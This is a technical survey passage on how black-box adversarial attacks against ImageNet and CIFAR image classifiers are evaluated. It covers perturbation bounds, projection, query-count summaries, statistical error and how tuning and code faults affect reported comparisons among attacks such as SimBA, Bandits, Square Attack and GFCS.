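Bandits was 20 percentage points behind projected gradient descent at ν = 2 but slightly ahead at ν = 2.5. The three black-box attacks kept their order, though the gap between Bandits and SimBA grew from 7.5 points to 43. A reader who saw only the results at ν = 2 would conclude that Bandits and SimBA were nearly equal on this network.

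### What a bound allows SimBA

SimBA reacts so strongly to the bound because of how its steps add up. Guo and colleagues derived the length of its perturbation exactly. At each step SimBA adds αₜqₜ to the change, where qₜ is a direction of length 1 and αₜ is ε, −ε or, if neither sign helped, 0. After T steps the total change is

δ = α₁q₁ + α₂q₂ + … + α_T q_T.

The directions are perpendicular to each other, so all the cross terms in the squared length are zero:

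‖δ‖₂² = α₁² + α₂² + … + α_T² ≤ T·ε², and therefore ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √T · ε.

The two sides are equal if SimBA keeps every step, so a bound of ν allows (ν/ε)² kept steps. The table gives this number, rounded down, for SimBA's default step length of 0.2 and for a step length of 2, which some later attacks use.

| Bound | Kept steps at ε = 0.2 | Kept steps at ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 625 | 6 |
| 12.27 | 3,763 | 37 |
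| 16.38 | 6,705 | 67 |

By these figures, SimBA with cosine waves reaches a distance of 5 after roughly 950 queries, because it keeps nearly every direction it tries and spends about 1.5 queries on each. That leaves more than 9,000 of its 10,000 queries unused. It would reach a bound of 16.38 only after about 10,000 queries, so the bound and the query cap would stop it at nearly the same point.

A rough calculation shows what the bound costs in progress towards a mistake. Suppose each kept step raises the loss by c·ε on average, for some constant c. When SimBA reaches the bound, it has raised the loss by

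(ν/ε)² · c·ε = c·ν²/ε.

Doubling the bound ν therefore quadruples the progress SimBA can make, whereas an attack that moved in a straight line would double its progress. Loosening the bound from 5 to 12.27 lets SimBA make about six times as much progress, and the straight-line attack about 2.5 times as much. The approximation fails once the loss stops rising steadily, but it explains why a loose bound suits SimBA.

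Guo and colleagues pointed out that, by the same formula, longer steps save queries but use up the distance faster. Halving the step length ε doubles the progress available within the bound but takes four times as many steps.

A targeted test by Andriushchenko and colleagues fits this account. They kept ν = 5 on Inception-v3, raised the query cap to 60,000 and found that SimBA worked best with a step length of 0.03. At that length, about 27,800 kept steps fit within the bound, instead of 625. SimBA failed on 25.5% of images and Square Attack on 33.5%, although the test covered only 200 images. SimBA averaged 30,576 queries where it succeeded. In the untargeted test at the same bound, SimBA had failed five times as often as Square Attack.

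The formula holds only for perpendicular directions and without projection. The directions in SimBA-ODS and GFCS are not perpendicular, and successive ones may point almost the same way. In the worst case the step lengths add, so with steps of length 2, the third kept step could cross a bound of 5, and the seventh a bound of 12.27.

### Projecting, or failing the attack afterwards

The original SimBA algorithm has no l2 bound. It keeps adding steps until the victim model misclassifies the input or the queries run out, and Guo and colleagues reported the average l2 norm of the perturbations alongside the query counts. Anyone who includes SimBA in a fixed-bound test has to decide what to do when a perturbation exceeds the bound.

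Andriushchenko and colleagues ran SimBA without a bound and counted a run as successful only if the final perturbation had an l2 norm below 5. They explained that SimBA tries to keep its perturbations small but does not limit their size. Under this rule, SimBA-DCT failed on 12.7% of images against ResNet-50, although its perturbations against the same kind of network had averaged only 3.06 in the original paper. The average perturbation can be well inside the bound even when the perturbations for a substantial minority of images exceed it.

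Lord and colleagues object to this practice, which they describe as common, because they think it penalizes SimBA for exceeding a limit it wasn't designed for. They argue that an experimenter who imposes a bound should make the obvious change needed for the algorithm to respect it. For SimBA, this means projecting each candidate image before querying it, which they did for every SimBA variant they tested.

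Projection lets SimBA continue after it reaches the bound. Suppose it has kept 625 perpendicular steps of length 0.2, which put it at a distance of exactly 5. Another perpendicular step would take it to √(25 + 0.04) ≈ 5.004, so projection shrinks the whole change by 0.08%. SimBA then loses 0.08% of the progress from 625 steps, or about half an average step. If the new direction is of average quality, SimBA still gains about half a step's progress. If the direction is less than half as good as the average, the loss does not improve and SimBA discards it. The attack can therefore keep replacing weaker directions with stronger ones. Without projection, no further step would stay within the bound, so the attack would fail unless its last step before the limit happened to succeed, which is unlikely.

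The choice affects how one explains SimBA's results. Andriushchenko and colleagues observed that its success rate stopped rising once its changes reached a length of 5, while Bandits and Square Attack continued to improve. They attributed this to SimBA's inability to undo earlier steps. But projection would have partly corrected those steps by shortening them a little each time, so the plateau also results from the scoring rule. Neither team reports SimBA with and without projection under otherwise equal conditions, so it is unknown how many failures projection would have prevented at ν = 5.

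Scoring afterwards is useful for measuring how well the published program does if an attacker runs it unchanged. The case for projection is stronger when comparing search methods, because NES, Bandits and P-RGF all project, SimBA can be made to project with a one-line change, and an attacker who knew the limit would have no reason to send images beyond it.

The dispute does not affect Square Attack's advantage in speed. Projection has no effect until SimBA reaches the bound, so it cannot change the early part of a run. After 200 queries, SimBA has kept at most about 130 cosine-wave steps and moved about 2.3 from the original image. Square Attack already had the higher success rate in that range.

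SimBA has also benefited from a limit chosen after the attacks were run. Guo and colleagues compared it on Google's image-labelling service with the Low Frequency Boundary Attack, a hard-label method that starts with a large perturbation and reduces it. They set the limit at the length of the longest perturbation in any successful SimBA run, so every SimBA success met it, and counted the Low Frequency Boundary Attack as successful only if it got below that limit. After 5,000 queries per image, SimBA had succeeded on about 70% of 50 images and the Low Frequency Boundary Attack on 25%. A limit fixed in advance could have excluded some of SimBA's successes.

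The projection formula that Yang and colleagues print multiplies the change by its length divided by ν, which would push an image that is too far away even further out. A reimplementation should multiply by ν divided by the length instead.

### The surrogate attacks at ν = 5

All the main results for GFCS use the looser formula. At that bound, attacks had little room to differ in success rate. On VGG-16 and ResNet-50, every complete attack that Lord and colleagues compared succeeded on at least 99.45% of images, with either one surrogate or four.

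They therefore repeated the untargeted tests on these two networks at ν = 5 and published the success curves. At low query counts, GFCS still succeeded on more images than any rival, with either one surrogate or four. At high query counts with a single surrogate, GFCS and SimBA-ODS levelled off at slightly lower success rates than some competitors, including ODS-RGF. GFCS is therefore still the best choice at this bound for an attacker with few queries, but one who can make thousands of queries and has only one surrogate might do slightly better with ODS-RGF.

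Lord and colleagues trace the failures to the second stage of GFCS, which is a form of SimBA-ODS and shares its weaknesses. They suggest using ODS-RGF for that stage instead, though this would make the program more complicated. The step length may also contribute. GFCS takes steps of length 2, which its designers chose once and kept for all their tests. Such a step covers a sixth of the distance to the bound at ν = 12.27 but two fifths at ν = 5, which makes fine corrections harder. ODS-RGF takes steps of length 0.5. The rerun does not separate the effect of the second-stage method from that of the step length, and a step length chosen for the tighter bound might remove some of the failures.

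The rerun also left out Inception-v3, which would have been the most informative victim. GFCS had its lowest single-surrogate success rate on that network, 98.60%, even at the loose bound. Moving to ν = 5 would also have tightened the limit there by a factor of 3.3 instead of 2.5. Whether surrogate attacks still need few queries on Inception-v3 at the tighter bound is therefore an open question.

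At the other extreme, the formula can make the task so easy that success rates don't distinguish the attacks. On CIFAR-10, Lord and colleagues set ν to 1.75 and attacked a ResNet-110 with a much smaller ResNet-20 as surrogate. Every method fooled the victim on every image well before 10,000 queries, so the researchers plotted only the first 500. GFCS was again the fastest. The root-mean-square change per value was 8 steps, the same as on ImageNet, so keeping it equal does not make two tasks equally hard.

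### Valid pixel values and rounding

Besides meeting the l2 bound, an image must keep every pixel value between 0 (darkest) and 1 (brightest). Andriushchenko and colleagues include this condition in their definition of an adversarial example, and Square Attack enforces it by clipping. For example, if a value of 0.95 would rise by 0.20, it stops at 1 and rises by only 0.05.

Clipping pixel values to the valid range never breaks the l2 bound, because the original value is valid and clipping moves an invalid value closer to it. Clipping does leave some of the permitted distance unused, especially in very dark or bright areas. Square Attack reuses the unused distance. The published tests of its design vary the tile pattern and the starting image but not this reuse, so its contribution is unknown. The pseudocode for SimBA and GFCS has no clipping step, so an implementation that followed it literally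 could count an image as a success even if its pixel values were outside the range an ordinary file can store.

Ordinary image files also store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and the papers in the first table do not report how this rounding would affect their attacks. Arithmetic suggests that the effects would be very unequal. To measure a slope, P-RGF moves the image by 0.0001·√D along a direction of length 1, which changes a typical value by 0.0001, or about a fortieth of the step between whole numbers. If the attack starts from an ordinary image file, rounding turns its first test images back into the original, and the victim returns identical scores. A move of length 0.3 in NES changes a typical Inception-v3 input value by 0.15 of a step, so rounding would undo most of that too. SimBA in the pixel basis changes a single value by 0.2, or 51 steps, which survives rounding unless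 clipping reduces it. Against a service that accepts only such files, the attacks that measure slopes would need much larger test movements, and their published query counts might not apply.

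## How should query counts be summarised when some attacks fail?

The mean query count over successful attacks leaves out the images on which the attack failed. This is probably why SimBA averaged fewer queries on Inception-v3 at an l2 bound of 5 than at the looser bound of 16.37.

The same effect can make a weak attack appear to need fewer queries than a strong one. Suppose we run two attacks on the same four images. Attack A needs 100 queries on each of the first two images and fails on the others. Attack B succeeds on all four, using 50, 50, 4,000 and 4,000 queries. B does better on every image, but its mean over successes is 2,025 queries, compared with 100 for A.

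### Four rules for the same runs

*Prior Convictions* (Ilyas et al.) reports enough figures to try several rules on the same runs. Its l2 experiment on Inception-v3 capped attacks at 10,000 queries per image. NES averaged 2,938 queries over its successes and failed on 34.4% of images. Bandits, with both its priors, averaged 1,858 and failed on 15.5%. By the first rule, which averages over successes only, Bandits is 1.6 times as efficient.

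Bandits succeeded on many images where NES failed, and these probably raise its mean query count. Ilyas and colleagues therefore also averaged its queries over only the images where NES succeeded. Bandits needed an average of 999 queries on those images, which makes it 2.9 times as efficient as NES.

The third rule charges each failure the full cap. If s is the success rate, m the mean over successes and B the cap, then

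mean queries per image = s·m + (1 − s)·B.

For NES this gives 0.656 × 2,938 + 0.344 × 10,000 ≈ 5,367, and for Bandits 0.845 × 1,858 + 0.155 × 10,000 ≈ 3,120, a ratio of 1.7. These are the average numbers of queries an attacker uses per image, because a failed attack uses all 10,000. Dividing by s gives a fourth figure, the average number of queries used per adversarial example obtained. It suits an attacker who doesn't mind which images the examples come from.

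The table applies all four rules to the three victims in the paper. Each cell gives NES first, then Bandits, then the ratio of the two.

| Rule | Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | 34.4%, 15.5% | 10.1%, 9.7% | 11.6%, 17.2% |
| Mean over own successes | 2,938, 1,858 (1.6) | 2,193, 993 (2.2) | 1,244, 594 (2.1) |
| Mean over images NES solved | 2,938, 999 (2.9) | 2,193, 1,195 (1.8) | 1,244, 1,219 (1.0) |
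| Failures charged 10,000 | 5,367, 3,120 (1.7) | 2,982, 1,867 (1.6) | 2,260, 2,212 (1.0) |
| Queries per adversarial example | 8,182, 3,692 (2.2) | 3,317, 2,067 (1.6) | 2,556, 2,671 (0.96) |

On VGG-16, whether Bandits has any advantage over NES depends on the summary rule. Bandits failed more often than NES, so its mean over successes leaves out more of the hard images. The twofold advantage disappears under the second and third rules, and under the fourth NES needs slightly fewer queries.

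These ratios come from the paper's tables. In the running text, the Inception-v3 advantage on NES's images is 5 times instead of 2.9, and Bandits fails three times less often instead of the 2.2 times implied by the table. Andriushchenko and colleagues later found a bug in the code for selecting images. Fixing it changes the figures for Bandits, but the four rules can still give conflicting results.

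The second rule also requires deciding how to count an image that NES solved and Bandits did not. On VGG-16, Bandits averaged 594 queries over all its successes but 1,219 over the images NES had solved. Leaving out the images that NES failed on can't explain the rise, because even if Bandits had solved all of those with zero queries, its mean over its other successes would be at most 691. The 1,219 must therefore include failures by Bandits. It is consistent with counting each failure as 10,000 queries, if about 6% of all the images were ones that NES solved and Bandits failed on.

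### Comparing only the images that every attack solved

Andriushchenko and colleagues avoided this problem by recomputing their l2 statistics on the images where all three attacks succeeded. On Inception-v3, SimBA averaged 651 queries over its own successes and Square Attack averaged 1,100, but SimBA failed five times as often. On the shared images, SimBA averaged 647 queries and Square Attack 352. The order also reversed on ResNet-50, where SimBA averaged 582 queries and Square Attack 616 over their own successes, but 563 and 287 on the shared images.

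*Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization* (2019) averages queries over the images that NES attacked successfully and calls this fairer than the plain average, which an attack's success rate can affect. In an l∞ test on CIFAR-10, the paper's new attack used 33% fewer queries than Bandits by the plain average and 53% fewer on the images where NES succeeded.

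Averaging queries over only the images on which every attack succeeds compares the attacks on the same images, but it leaves out the hard images on which only the stronger attacks succeed. The set of images also depends on which attacks are in the comparison. Adding one weak attack could shrink it to the easiest images and change every other attack's mean.

Counting each failed attack as having used the full query cap keeps every image in the summary, but it can also reverse a ranking. In the targeted l2 test by Andriushchenko and colleagues, which had a cap of 60,000 queries, Square Attack had the lowest mean query count over successful attacks but the highest failure rate. The last column includes failures, counted at the cap.

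| Attack | Failure rate | Mean over successes | Median over successes | Failures charged 60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandits | 24.5% | 20,489 | 17,122 | 30,169 |
| SimBA | 25.5% | 30,576 | 30,180 | 38,079 |
| Square Attack | 33.5% | 19,794 | 15,946 | 33,263 |

Bandits needs the fewest queries once each failure is counted as 60,000 queries. This count is still lenient, because a failure shows only that 60,000 queries were not enough, and perhaps no number would have been.

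### Means and medians

Even among successes, the mean can be a poor guide to the typical image. Guo and colleagues attacked 1,000 images on a ResNet-50 and found that most needed few queries while a small number needed very many. SimBA had a median of 944 queries and a mean of 1,665, while SimBA-DCT had a median of 582 and a mean of 1,283 (according to the table; the text says 1,232). Guo and colleagues considered the median much more representative. Lord and colleagues left out means because they thought them unsuitable for distributions with such long tails.

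In Guo and colleagues' targeted attacks, SimBA-DCT had a lower median query count than plain SimBA (4,854 against 7,038) but a higher mean (8,824 against 7,899), because it was much slower on the difficult images. It also succeeded on only 96.5% of images, while plain SimBA succeeded on all of them.

A median query count doesn't show how an attack performs on the slower half of the images. In Lord and colleagues' tests against VGG-16 with one surrogate, GFCS had a median of 6 queries both with and without its ODS fallback, but it failed on 0.1% of images with the fallback and 41% without it.

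Even rare failures can add many queries that the median doesn't show. Against Inception-v3 with one surrogate, GFCS had a median of 18 queries and failed on 1.4% of images. With a cap of 10,000 queries, those failures alone add 140 queries to the mean per image. ODS-RGF had a median of 77 but failed on only 0.05% of images, which adds 5. An attacker who pays per query and never gives up before the cap might therefore prefer ODS-RGF despite its higher median.

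Medians also need a rule for failures. If an attack succeeds on a share s of the images, its median over successes is the number of queries by which it has succeeded on s/2 of all images, while a median that includes failures is the number by which it has succeeded on half of all images. The two are nearly the same when failures are rare, as in Guo and colleagues' untargeted tests, but can differ greatly when failures are common.

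Andriushchenko and colleagues computed their medians over successful attacks only. On Inception-v3 at ν = 5, SimBA had succeeded on 32% of the images by its median of 564 queries, and Square Attack had succeeded on 46% by its median of 385. The two medians therefore understate Square Attack's lead, because they don't show that it had also succeeded on more images.

Lord and colleagues included failed attacks when calculating median query counts. Against Inception-v3 with one surrogate, GFCS without its fallback failed on most images, so their table reports "failure" instead of a number. The median over successful attacks alone would probably have been small.

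### The success curve

Plotting a success curve removes the need to choose between these summaries. The curve shows F(t), the share of images an attack has solved after t queries. The success rate at query budget B is F(B), and the median including failures is the first t at which F(t) reaches 0.5.

The mean with failures charged the full cap also follows from the curve. For one image,

min(Q, B) = [Q > 0] + [Q > 1] + … + [Q > B − 1],

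where Q is the number of queries the attack needs and each bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it is false. If Q = 3 and B = 10, the first three brackets equal 1 and the rest equal 0, so the sum is 3. If the attack fails, all B brackets equal 1 and the sum is B. Averaging over images turns each bracket [Q > t] into the share of images still unsolved after t queries, which is 1 − F(t). Therefore

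E[min(Q, B)] = Σ (1 − F(t)), summed over t from 0 to B − 1.

This is the area between the success curve and the line at 100%, up to the cap. Removing the charge for failures and dividing by the success rate gives the mean over successes:

(E[min(Q, B)] − B·(1 − F(B))) / F(B).

For Bandits on Inception-v3, that is (3,120 − 1,550) / 0.845 ≈ 1,858, which matches the published figure. The mean over shared images cannot be calculated from the curve, because it depends on which images each attack solved as well as how many.

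Ilyas and colleagues also plotted the mean queries per success at each success rate, which can be computed from the curve. At a 50% success rate, this is the mean over the half of the images that needed the fewest queries. It lets readers compare attacks over equal numbers of successes, though not necessarily on the same images. Bandits used fewer queries on average than NES at every success rate plotted.

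If one attack's success curve is above another's everywhere, it does better on success rate, on the median including failures and on the mean with failures counted at the cap, whatever the cap. If the curves cross, the ranking can depend on the cap. Suppose attack A succeeds on 80% of images after 100 queries and never succeeds on the rest, while attack B succeeds on every image after 600. With failures counted at the cap, A has the lower mean for caps between 100 and 2,600 queries, and B has the lower mean for caps above 2,600.

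| Query cap | Success rate, A and B | Mean with failures charged the cap, A and B |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 80%, 0% | 180, 500 |
| 1,000 | 80%, 100% | 280, 600 |
| 5,000 | 80%, 100% | 1,080, 600 |

The ranking by success rate reverses at a cap of 600. With failures counted at the cap, the ranking by mean queries reverses only at 2,600, where 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 2,600 = 600. A has the lower median and the lower mean over successes at every cap above 600. Guo and colleagues' untargeted curves for SimBA and SimBA-DCT cross in the same way.

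Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2026) report a ranking that depends on the query cap. *STROKE* describes an attack that places small coloured rectangles on an image and limits the area they cover instead of the l2 distance. The paper counts each failure as using the full cap and puts medians and success-only figures in a supplement. In untargeted attacks on ResNet-50 at a 2% area setting, the rival attack IMPACT averaged slightly fewer queries than STROKE at a cap of 5,000 (676 against 700). At a cap of 10,000, STROKE averaged fewer (796 against 1,044).

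These figures need care, because IMPACT's do not fit the area formula. Raising the cap from 5,000 to 10,000 adds 5,000 terms to the sum, each a failure rate between those at the two caps. STROKE's failure rate fell from 3.2% to 1.6%, so its mean should rise by between 80 and 160 queries, and it rose by 96. IMPACT's failure rate fell from 5.8% to 3.6%, so its mean should rise by between 180 and 290, but it rose by 368.

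IMPACT's two figures therefore can't both come from a single set of runs cut off at two points and scored by this rule. Gupta and colleagues took them from the IMPACT paper, which may have used separate runs or another way of counting. When they reran both attacks under the same conditions with a cap of 10,000 queries, STROKE's lead shrank from 248 queries to 43.

Unequal caps don't always invalidate a comparison. *Reinforcement Learning Platform for Adversarial Black-box Attacks with Custom Distortion Filters* (2025) caps its own attack at 3,500 queries and its rivals at 10,000. The new attack succeeded on every image within its cap, so a higher cap would not change its mean query count. The rivals' means over successes do depend on the cap, because a cap of 3,500 would have removed their slowest successes. A success curve would let readers compare all the attacks at either cap.

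### What counts as one query

A cap may limit iterations rather than queries. Guo and colleagues limited untargeted SimBA to 10,000 iterations of one or two queries each, which allows up to 20,000 queries, plus one for the original image. They describe their targeted limit of 30,000 iterations as 60,000 queries. On Inception-v3, some of their untargeted successes took more than 10,000 queries and would have been failures under the cap that Ilyas and colleagues used.

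Fu and colleagues cap the number of queries and point out that an attack may complete fewer iterations than that. This is safer than capping iterations, because an attack can't gain extra queries by using more per iteration.

Despite this ambiguity, SimBA-DCT has a lower mean query count than plain SimBA. If each failure is counted as 20,000 queries, the maximum allowed, the means are about 1,695 for SimBA-DCT and 1,922 for plain SimBA.

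Queries that check whether an attack has succeeded can matter more. If the published averages in *Prior Convictions* omit them, counting one check per step would take Bandits from two queries per step to three, raising its average by half, and NES from ten to eleven, raising its average by only a tenth. On Inception-v3, the means over successful attacks would become about 2,787 for Bandits and 3,232 for NES, so NES would need 1.2 times as many queries as Bandits instead of 1.6 times.

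Papers also differ on whether to count the query on the original image. Square Attack counts the first altered image as the first query in its l∞ median of 1 on VGG, so it leaves out the original. STROKE's pseudocode starts its counter after the victim model has scored the original. This difference of one query hardly matters in a total of 1,000, but it is a quarter of a median of 4.

STROKE counts rounds, and in each round it tests one candidate for every image still under attack. Its pseudocode proposes rectangles in groups of 25 and keeps the same batch of images for the whole group. If an image succeeds on the first proposal, the attack can therefore send it to the victim model 24 more times after its count has stopped. An experimenter can ignore those extra inputs, but a service that charges for predictions would bill for them.

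### How much of a gap is chance?

An attack's measured failure rate depends partly on which images are sampled. For a failure rate p measured on n images, the standard error, which is the typical size of the sampling error, is about √(p(1 − p)/n). In the targeted test above, Andriushchenko and colleagues used only 200 images, which gives standard errors of about 3 percentage points for both Bandits and Square Attack. If the two results vary independently, the 9-point difference between them is only about twice its own standard error. With 10,000 images, as in *Prior Convictions*, sampling error could not plausibly explain a difference that large.

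No such simple formula works for the median of a skewed distribution, so Lord and colleagues used the bootstrap. They drew many new samples of the same size from the tested images, with repeats allowed, and recomputed the median for each to see how much it varied. They attacked 2,000 images per victim, about twice the usual number, and gave standard errors for the medians and 95% intervals for the success curves.

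Standard errors help identify which small gaps between median query counts may be noise. On ResNet-50 with one surrogate, GFCS had a median of 4 ± 0.4 queries and SimBA++ 5 ± 0.5. If the two medians are treated as independent, their difference is only 1.6 times its standard error. Several of the attacks differ in success rate by only 0.05 percentage points, which is one image out of 2,000.

A standard error of zero can also make a median seem more certain than it is. Lord and colleagues give ODS-RGF's median query count on VGG-16 as 44 ± 0.0. The error is zero because the attack's counts come in multiples of eleven, so nearly every bootstrap sample has the same median.

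Using the same images for every attack, as Lord and colleagues did, makes a more sensitive comparison possible. If X and Y are two attacks' counts on the same image, then

Var(X − Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2·Cov(X, Y).

The covariance is positive when images that are hard for one attack tend to be hard for the other. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023), a comparison of 29 query-based attacks, found that some images are hard for all of them, largely because they lie far from the victim's decision boundary. Bootstrapping the difference between two attacks on shared images removes much of this common variation, which remains when standard errors are computed separately for each attack.

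Zheng and colleagues also tested whether the choice of images matters by comparing results across five random sets of 1,000 ImageNet images, with one image per class in each set. They concluded that such a set is varied enough to measure an attack's performance reliably. Their formula for the average divides by all 1,000 images, including those on which the attack failed.

Query counts also vary with the attacks' random choices. Andriushchenko and colleagues ran Square Attack ten times on ResNet-50 at ν = 5 with different random seeds. The mean was 638 queries with a standard deviation of 12, and the median was 163 with a standard deviation of 8. The median varied more on the handwritten-digit classifier trained to resist attacks, where it was 742 with a standard deviation of 78 at ν = 2.

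*GRAPE* (2026), which uses a statistical model of the victim's responses to search for adversarial examples, reports the number of queries to the first success and the success rate as the budget grows. It compares attacks, paired by run, with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test. The test ranks the differences by size instead of averaging them, so a few very large counts can't dominate the result.

Suppose the mean counts each failure as the full query cap. With 2,000 images and a cap of 10,000, one extra failure then adds 5 queries to the mean, which is almost as many as GFCS's median on VGG-16. A few images can therefore decide the ranking by this mean when the attacks solve most images in a handful of queries.

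## How much of a reported gain comes from settings and code?

Changing one setting can reduce an attack's query count more than a new search method does. In 2022, Lord and colleagues compared GFCS with earlier surrogate-based attacks, including SimBA-ODS. They found that a longer step reduced SimBA-ODS's median on VGG-16 from 117 queries to 15, compared with 6 for GFCS.

### The same attacks with different settings

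The table covers Lord and colleagues' main untargeted tests with a single surrogate, ResNet-152. The tests used 2,000 images per victim, a cap of 10,000 queries and the looser bound of √(0.001·D). Each cell gives the median number of queries, then the success rate.

| Attack | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimBA-ODS, default step of 0.2 | 117, 99.45% | 91.5, 99.65% | 275, 95.10% |
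| SimBA-ODS, step of 2 | 15, 99.65% | 11, 99.90% | 36, 98.50% |
| P-RGF, default settings | 128, 99.95% | 62, 100% | 282, 99.25% |
| P-RGF, settings of ODS-RGF | 48, 99.90% | 16, 99.95% | 90, 99.00% |
| ODS-RGF | 44, 99.95% | 33, 100% | 77, 99.95% |
| SimBA++ | 30, 100% | 5, 100% | 59, 99.4% |
| LeBA | 8, 100% | no result | 27, 99.45% |
| GFCS | 6, 99.90% | 4, 99.85% | 18, 98.60% |

Because two of the rivals ran with two sets of settings, we can split their apparent disadvantage into a part due to settings and a part that remains. For SimBA-ODS and GFCS on VGG-16,

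117/6 = (117/15) × (15/6), or 19.5 = 7.8 × 2.5.

The longer step accounts for a factor of 7.8, and GFCS keeps an advantage of a factor of 2.5. The next table shows the same breakdown for every victim model and for the gap between P-RGF and its successor, ODS-RGF.

| Comparison | Victim | Whole gap | Due to settings | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimBA-ODS against GFCS | VGG-16 | 19.5 | 7.8 | 2.5 |
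| | ResNet-50 | 22.9 | 8.3 | 2.8 |
| | Inception-v3 | 15.3 | 7.6 | 2.0 |
| P-RGF against ODS-RGF | VGG-16 | 2.9 | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| | ResNet-50 | 1.9 | 3.9 | 0.5 |
| | Inception-v3 | 3.7 | 3.1 | 1.2 |

GFCS is still two to three times as efficient as SimBA-ODS when both take steps of length 2. Since GFCS falls back on SimBA-ODS, this remaining factor measures the benefit of trying the surrogate's own gradient first. The split between step length and method could differ if it were calculated starting from GFCS with a step of 0.2, but the table has no such run.

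When the settings match, ODS-RGF's lead over P-RGF falls to only 4 queries on VGG-16 and 13 on Inception-v3, each a difference of two to two and a half standard errors. On ResNet-50, P-RGF needs half as many queries as ODS-RGF, with a success rate 0.05 percentage points lower. Lord and colleagues concluded that most of the measured benefit of ODS-RGF over P-RGF came from its different default settings.

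### Why these settings matter so much

Longer steps explain most of SimBA-ODS's reported gain. If each kept step raises the loss in proportion to its length, steps ten times as long should require about a tenth as many queries. The measured reduction was about eightfold, and it was similar with four surrogates. Even if every step pointed the same way, an attack would need to keep 62 steps of length 0.2 to reach the VGG-16 bound of 12.27, but only seven steps of length 2.

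The default step length of 0.2 made more sense in Tashiro and colleagues' experiment. They copied it from SimBA so that SimBA-DCT and SimBA-ODS would run with identical settings. They also reported perturbation size, which SimBA-ODS roughly halved. A fixed-bound test doesn't reward smaller perturbations, so the default made SimBA-ODS look worse than it was on this task. Identical settings can also be unfair, because two attacks may work best with different step lengths.

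Lord and colleagues changed two P-RGF settings together, reducing the number of random directions per gradient estimate from 50 to 10 and the step length from 2 to 0.5. Using fewer directions saves queries in two ways. A full estimate takes 12 queries instead of 52, and P-RGF can more easily skip the random directions and follow the surrogate alone. For VGG-16 and ResNet-50, it now does this when the surrogate's gradient and the victim's have a cosine similarity of at least 0.011, instead of 0.026. The shorter step probably adds queries because the image moves less each time, though it also allows finer corrections. Without runs that change one setting at a time, we can't tell how much each contributed.

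Square Attack is less sensitive to its settings. The main one is the share of the image that its first windows cover. Andriushchenko and colleagues tried values from 5% to 40% on ResNet-50 at ν = 5 and found roughly the same failure rate and query efficiency throughout. Performance was slightly worse at 1.25% and 2.5%. Replacing the patterned starting grid with other starting images raised the mean number of queries from 616 to at most 696.

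### Who did the tuning?

Lord and colleagues were also promoting their own attack, GFCS. They chose its step length by a small grid search on images outside the 2,000 test images, which avoided fitting it to the test set. But they searched on the same three victim networks that they later attacked, and an attacker who faces an unfamiliar network would not have that advantage.

They could have tuned the setting further in favor of GFCS. They used a step of 2 for every victim, although separate values would have worked better, and they did not pursue lower query counts that would have reduced the success rate by about 1%. They also published the retuned results for SimBA-ODS and P-RGF, which make the advantage of GFCS look smaller. If the table had included only the default SimBA-ODS, it would have shown a twentyfold advantage on VGG-16.

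The tuning was still uneven. Lord and colleagues say that they replaced a rival method's default settings whenever they found better ones, but they describe a search only for GFCS. The better step for SimBA-ODS was the one chosen for GFCS, and the better settings for P-RGF were the defaults of ODS-RGF. A search designed for SimBA-ODS might have reduced its median query count further.

Settings matter most in the comparison with LeBA, the closest rival to GFCS. GFCS needed a median of 6 queries on VGG-16 and 18 on Inception-v3, while LeBA needed 8 and 27. These gaps, of 1.3 and 1.5 times, are far smaller than the changes retuning produced in SimBA-ODS and P-RGF. LeBA ran with its published settings, and Yang and colleagues had pointed out that two of them might be improved: how often the attack tries a transfer step, and how many iterations that step takes. The comparison therefore supports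 GFCS as a simpler attack that performs about as well as LeBA or better, but it doesn't establish that GFCS searches more efficiently than a well-tuned LeBA would. The medians also leave out the queries LeBA used beforehand to train its surrogate on 1,000 other images.

### Faults in the code

Lord and colleagues also found problems in the rivals' public programs, and corrected those they could before running the comparison.

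Some programs gave surrogates images of the wrong size. Most of the surrogates were trained on 224 × 224 pixel images, so objects in Inception-v3's larger images appear a third larger than in training. The programs still run because a pooling layer near the end of the network averages a feature map of any size down to a fixed one. But the mismatch in scale can make the surrogate's gradient less useful for attacking the victim. This would put attacks that rely heavily on a surrogate at a disadvantage, and wouldn't affect surrogate-free attacks such as Square Attack. It could also make a new attack with correct resizing look better than an old one that searches in the same way.

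Lord and colleagues fixed this by adding a resizing layer at the start of each surrogate, for both their own attack and the rival attacks. The layer is differentiable, so the surrogate's gradient matches the victim's image size. They give no query counts from before the fix, so the size of its effect is unknown.

LeBA's public code prepared the input images in a non-standard way, and Lord and colleagues replaced this with the usual procedure. Preparation affects which images a network classifies correctly and how confident it is, so a mistake can make the victim network easier or harder to fool. We can't tell from the description which effect this mistake had.

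The LeBA program also crashed before finishing the ResNet-50 images. Lord and colleagues left the entry blank, which was safer than computing a median from the completed images, since those might have been easier than the rest. LeBA might have matched or beaten GFCS on ResNet-50, because SimBA++ came within one query of GFCS there and LeBA had a lower median than SimBA++ on both of the other victim models.

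ODS-RGF had no public implementation, so Lord and colleagues rewrote P-RGF in another software framework and modified their version to produce ODS-RGF. An error in the rewrite, or a detail missing from the published description, could make either attack look weaker than it is. The comparison between P-RGF and ODS-RGF is more reliable than most, because the two share most of their code. The P-RGF code supported only untargeted attacks, and no targeted code was available for LeBA, so the targeted experiment compared GFCS only with SimBA-ODS.

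Yang and colleagues had faced a similar problem with Subspace Attack, a surrogate-assisted method with no published l2 settings, so they adapted settings from Bandits. With these settings, Subspace Attack averaged 1,636 queries on Inception-v3, nearly twice as many as Bandits, which uses no surrogate. The method may be weak under the l2 norm, or the borrowed settings may not have suited it.

We have figures from before and after the repair of one fault in the public Bandits code. Networks trained on ImageNet usually receive standardised images, with each colour channel shifted and rescaled. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that the code skipped this step when selecting images to attack, so it kept only those that the network classified correctly without standardisation. These images were probably unusually easy to classify, which would make them harder to attack.

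| Victim | Published Bandits result | Result after the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 15.5% failed, mean 1,858 | 9.8% failed, mean 1,486 |
| ResNet-50 | 9.7% failed, mean 993 | 6.8% failed, mean 939 |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% failed, mean 594 | 10.2% failed, mean 511 |

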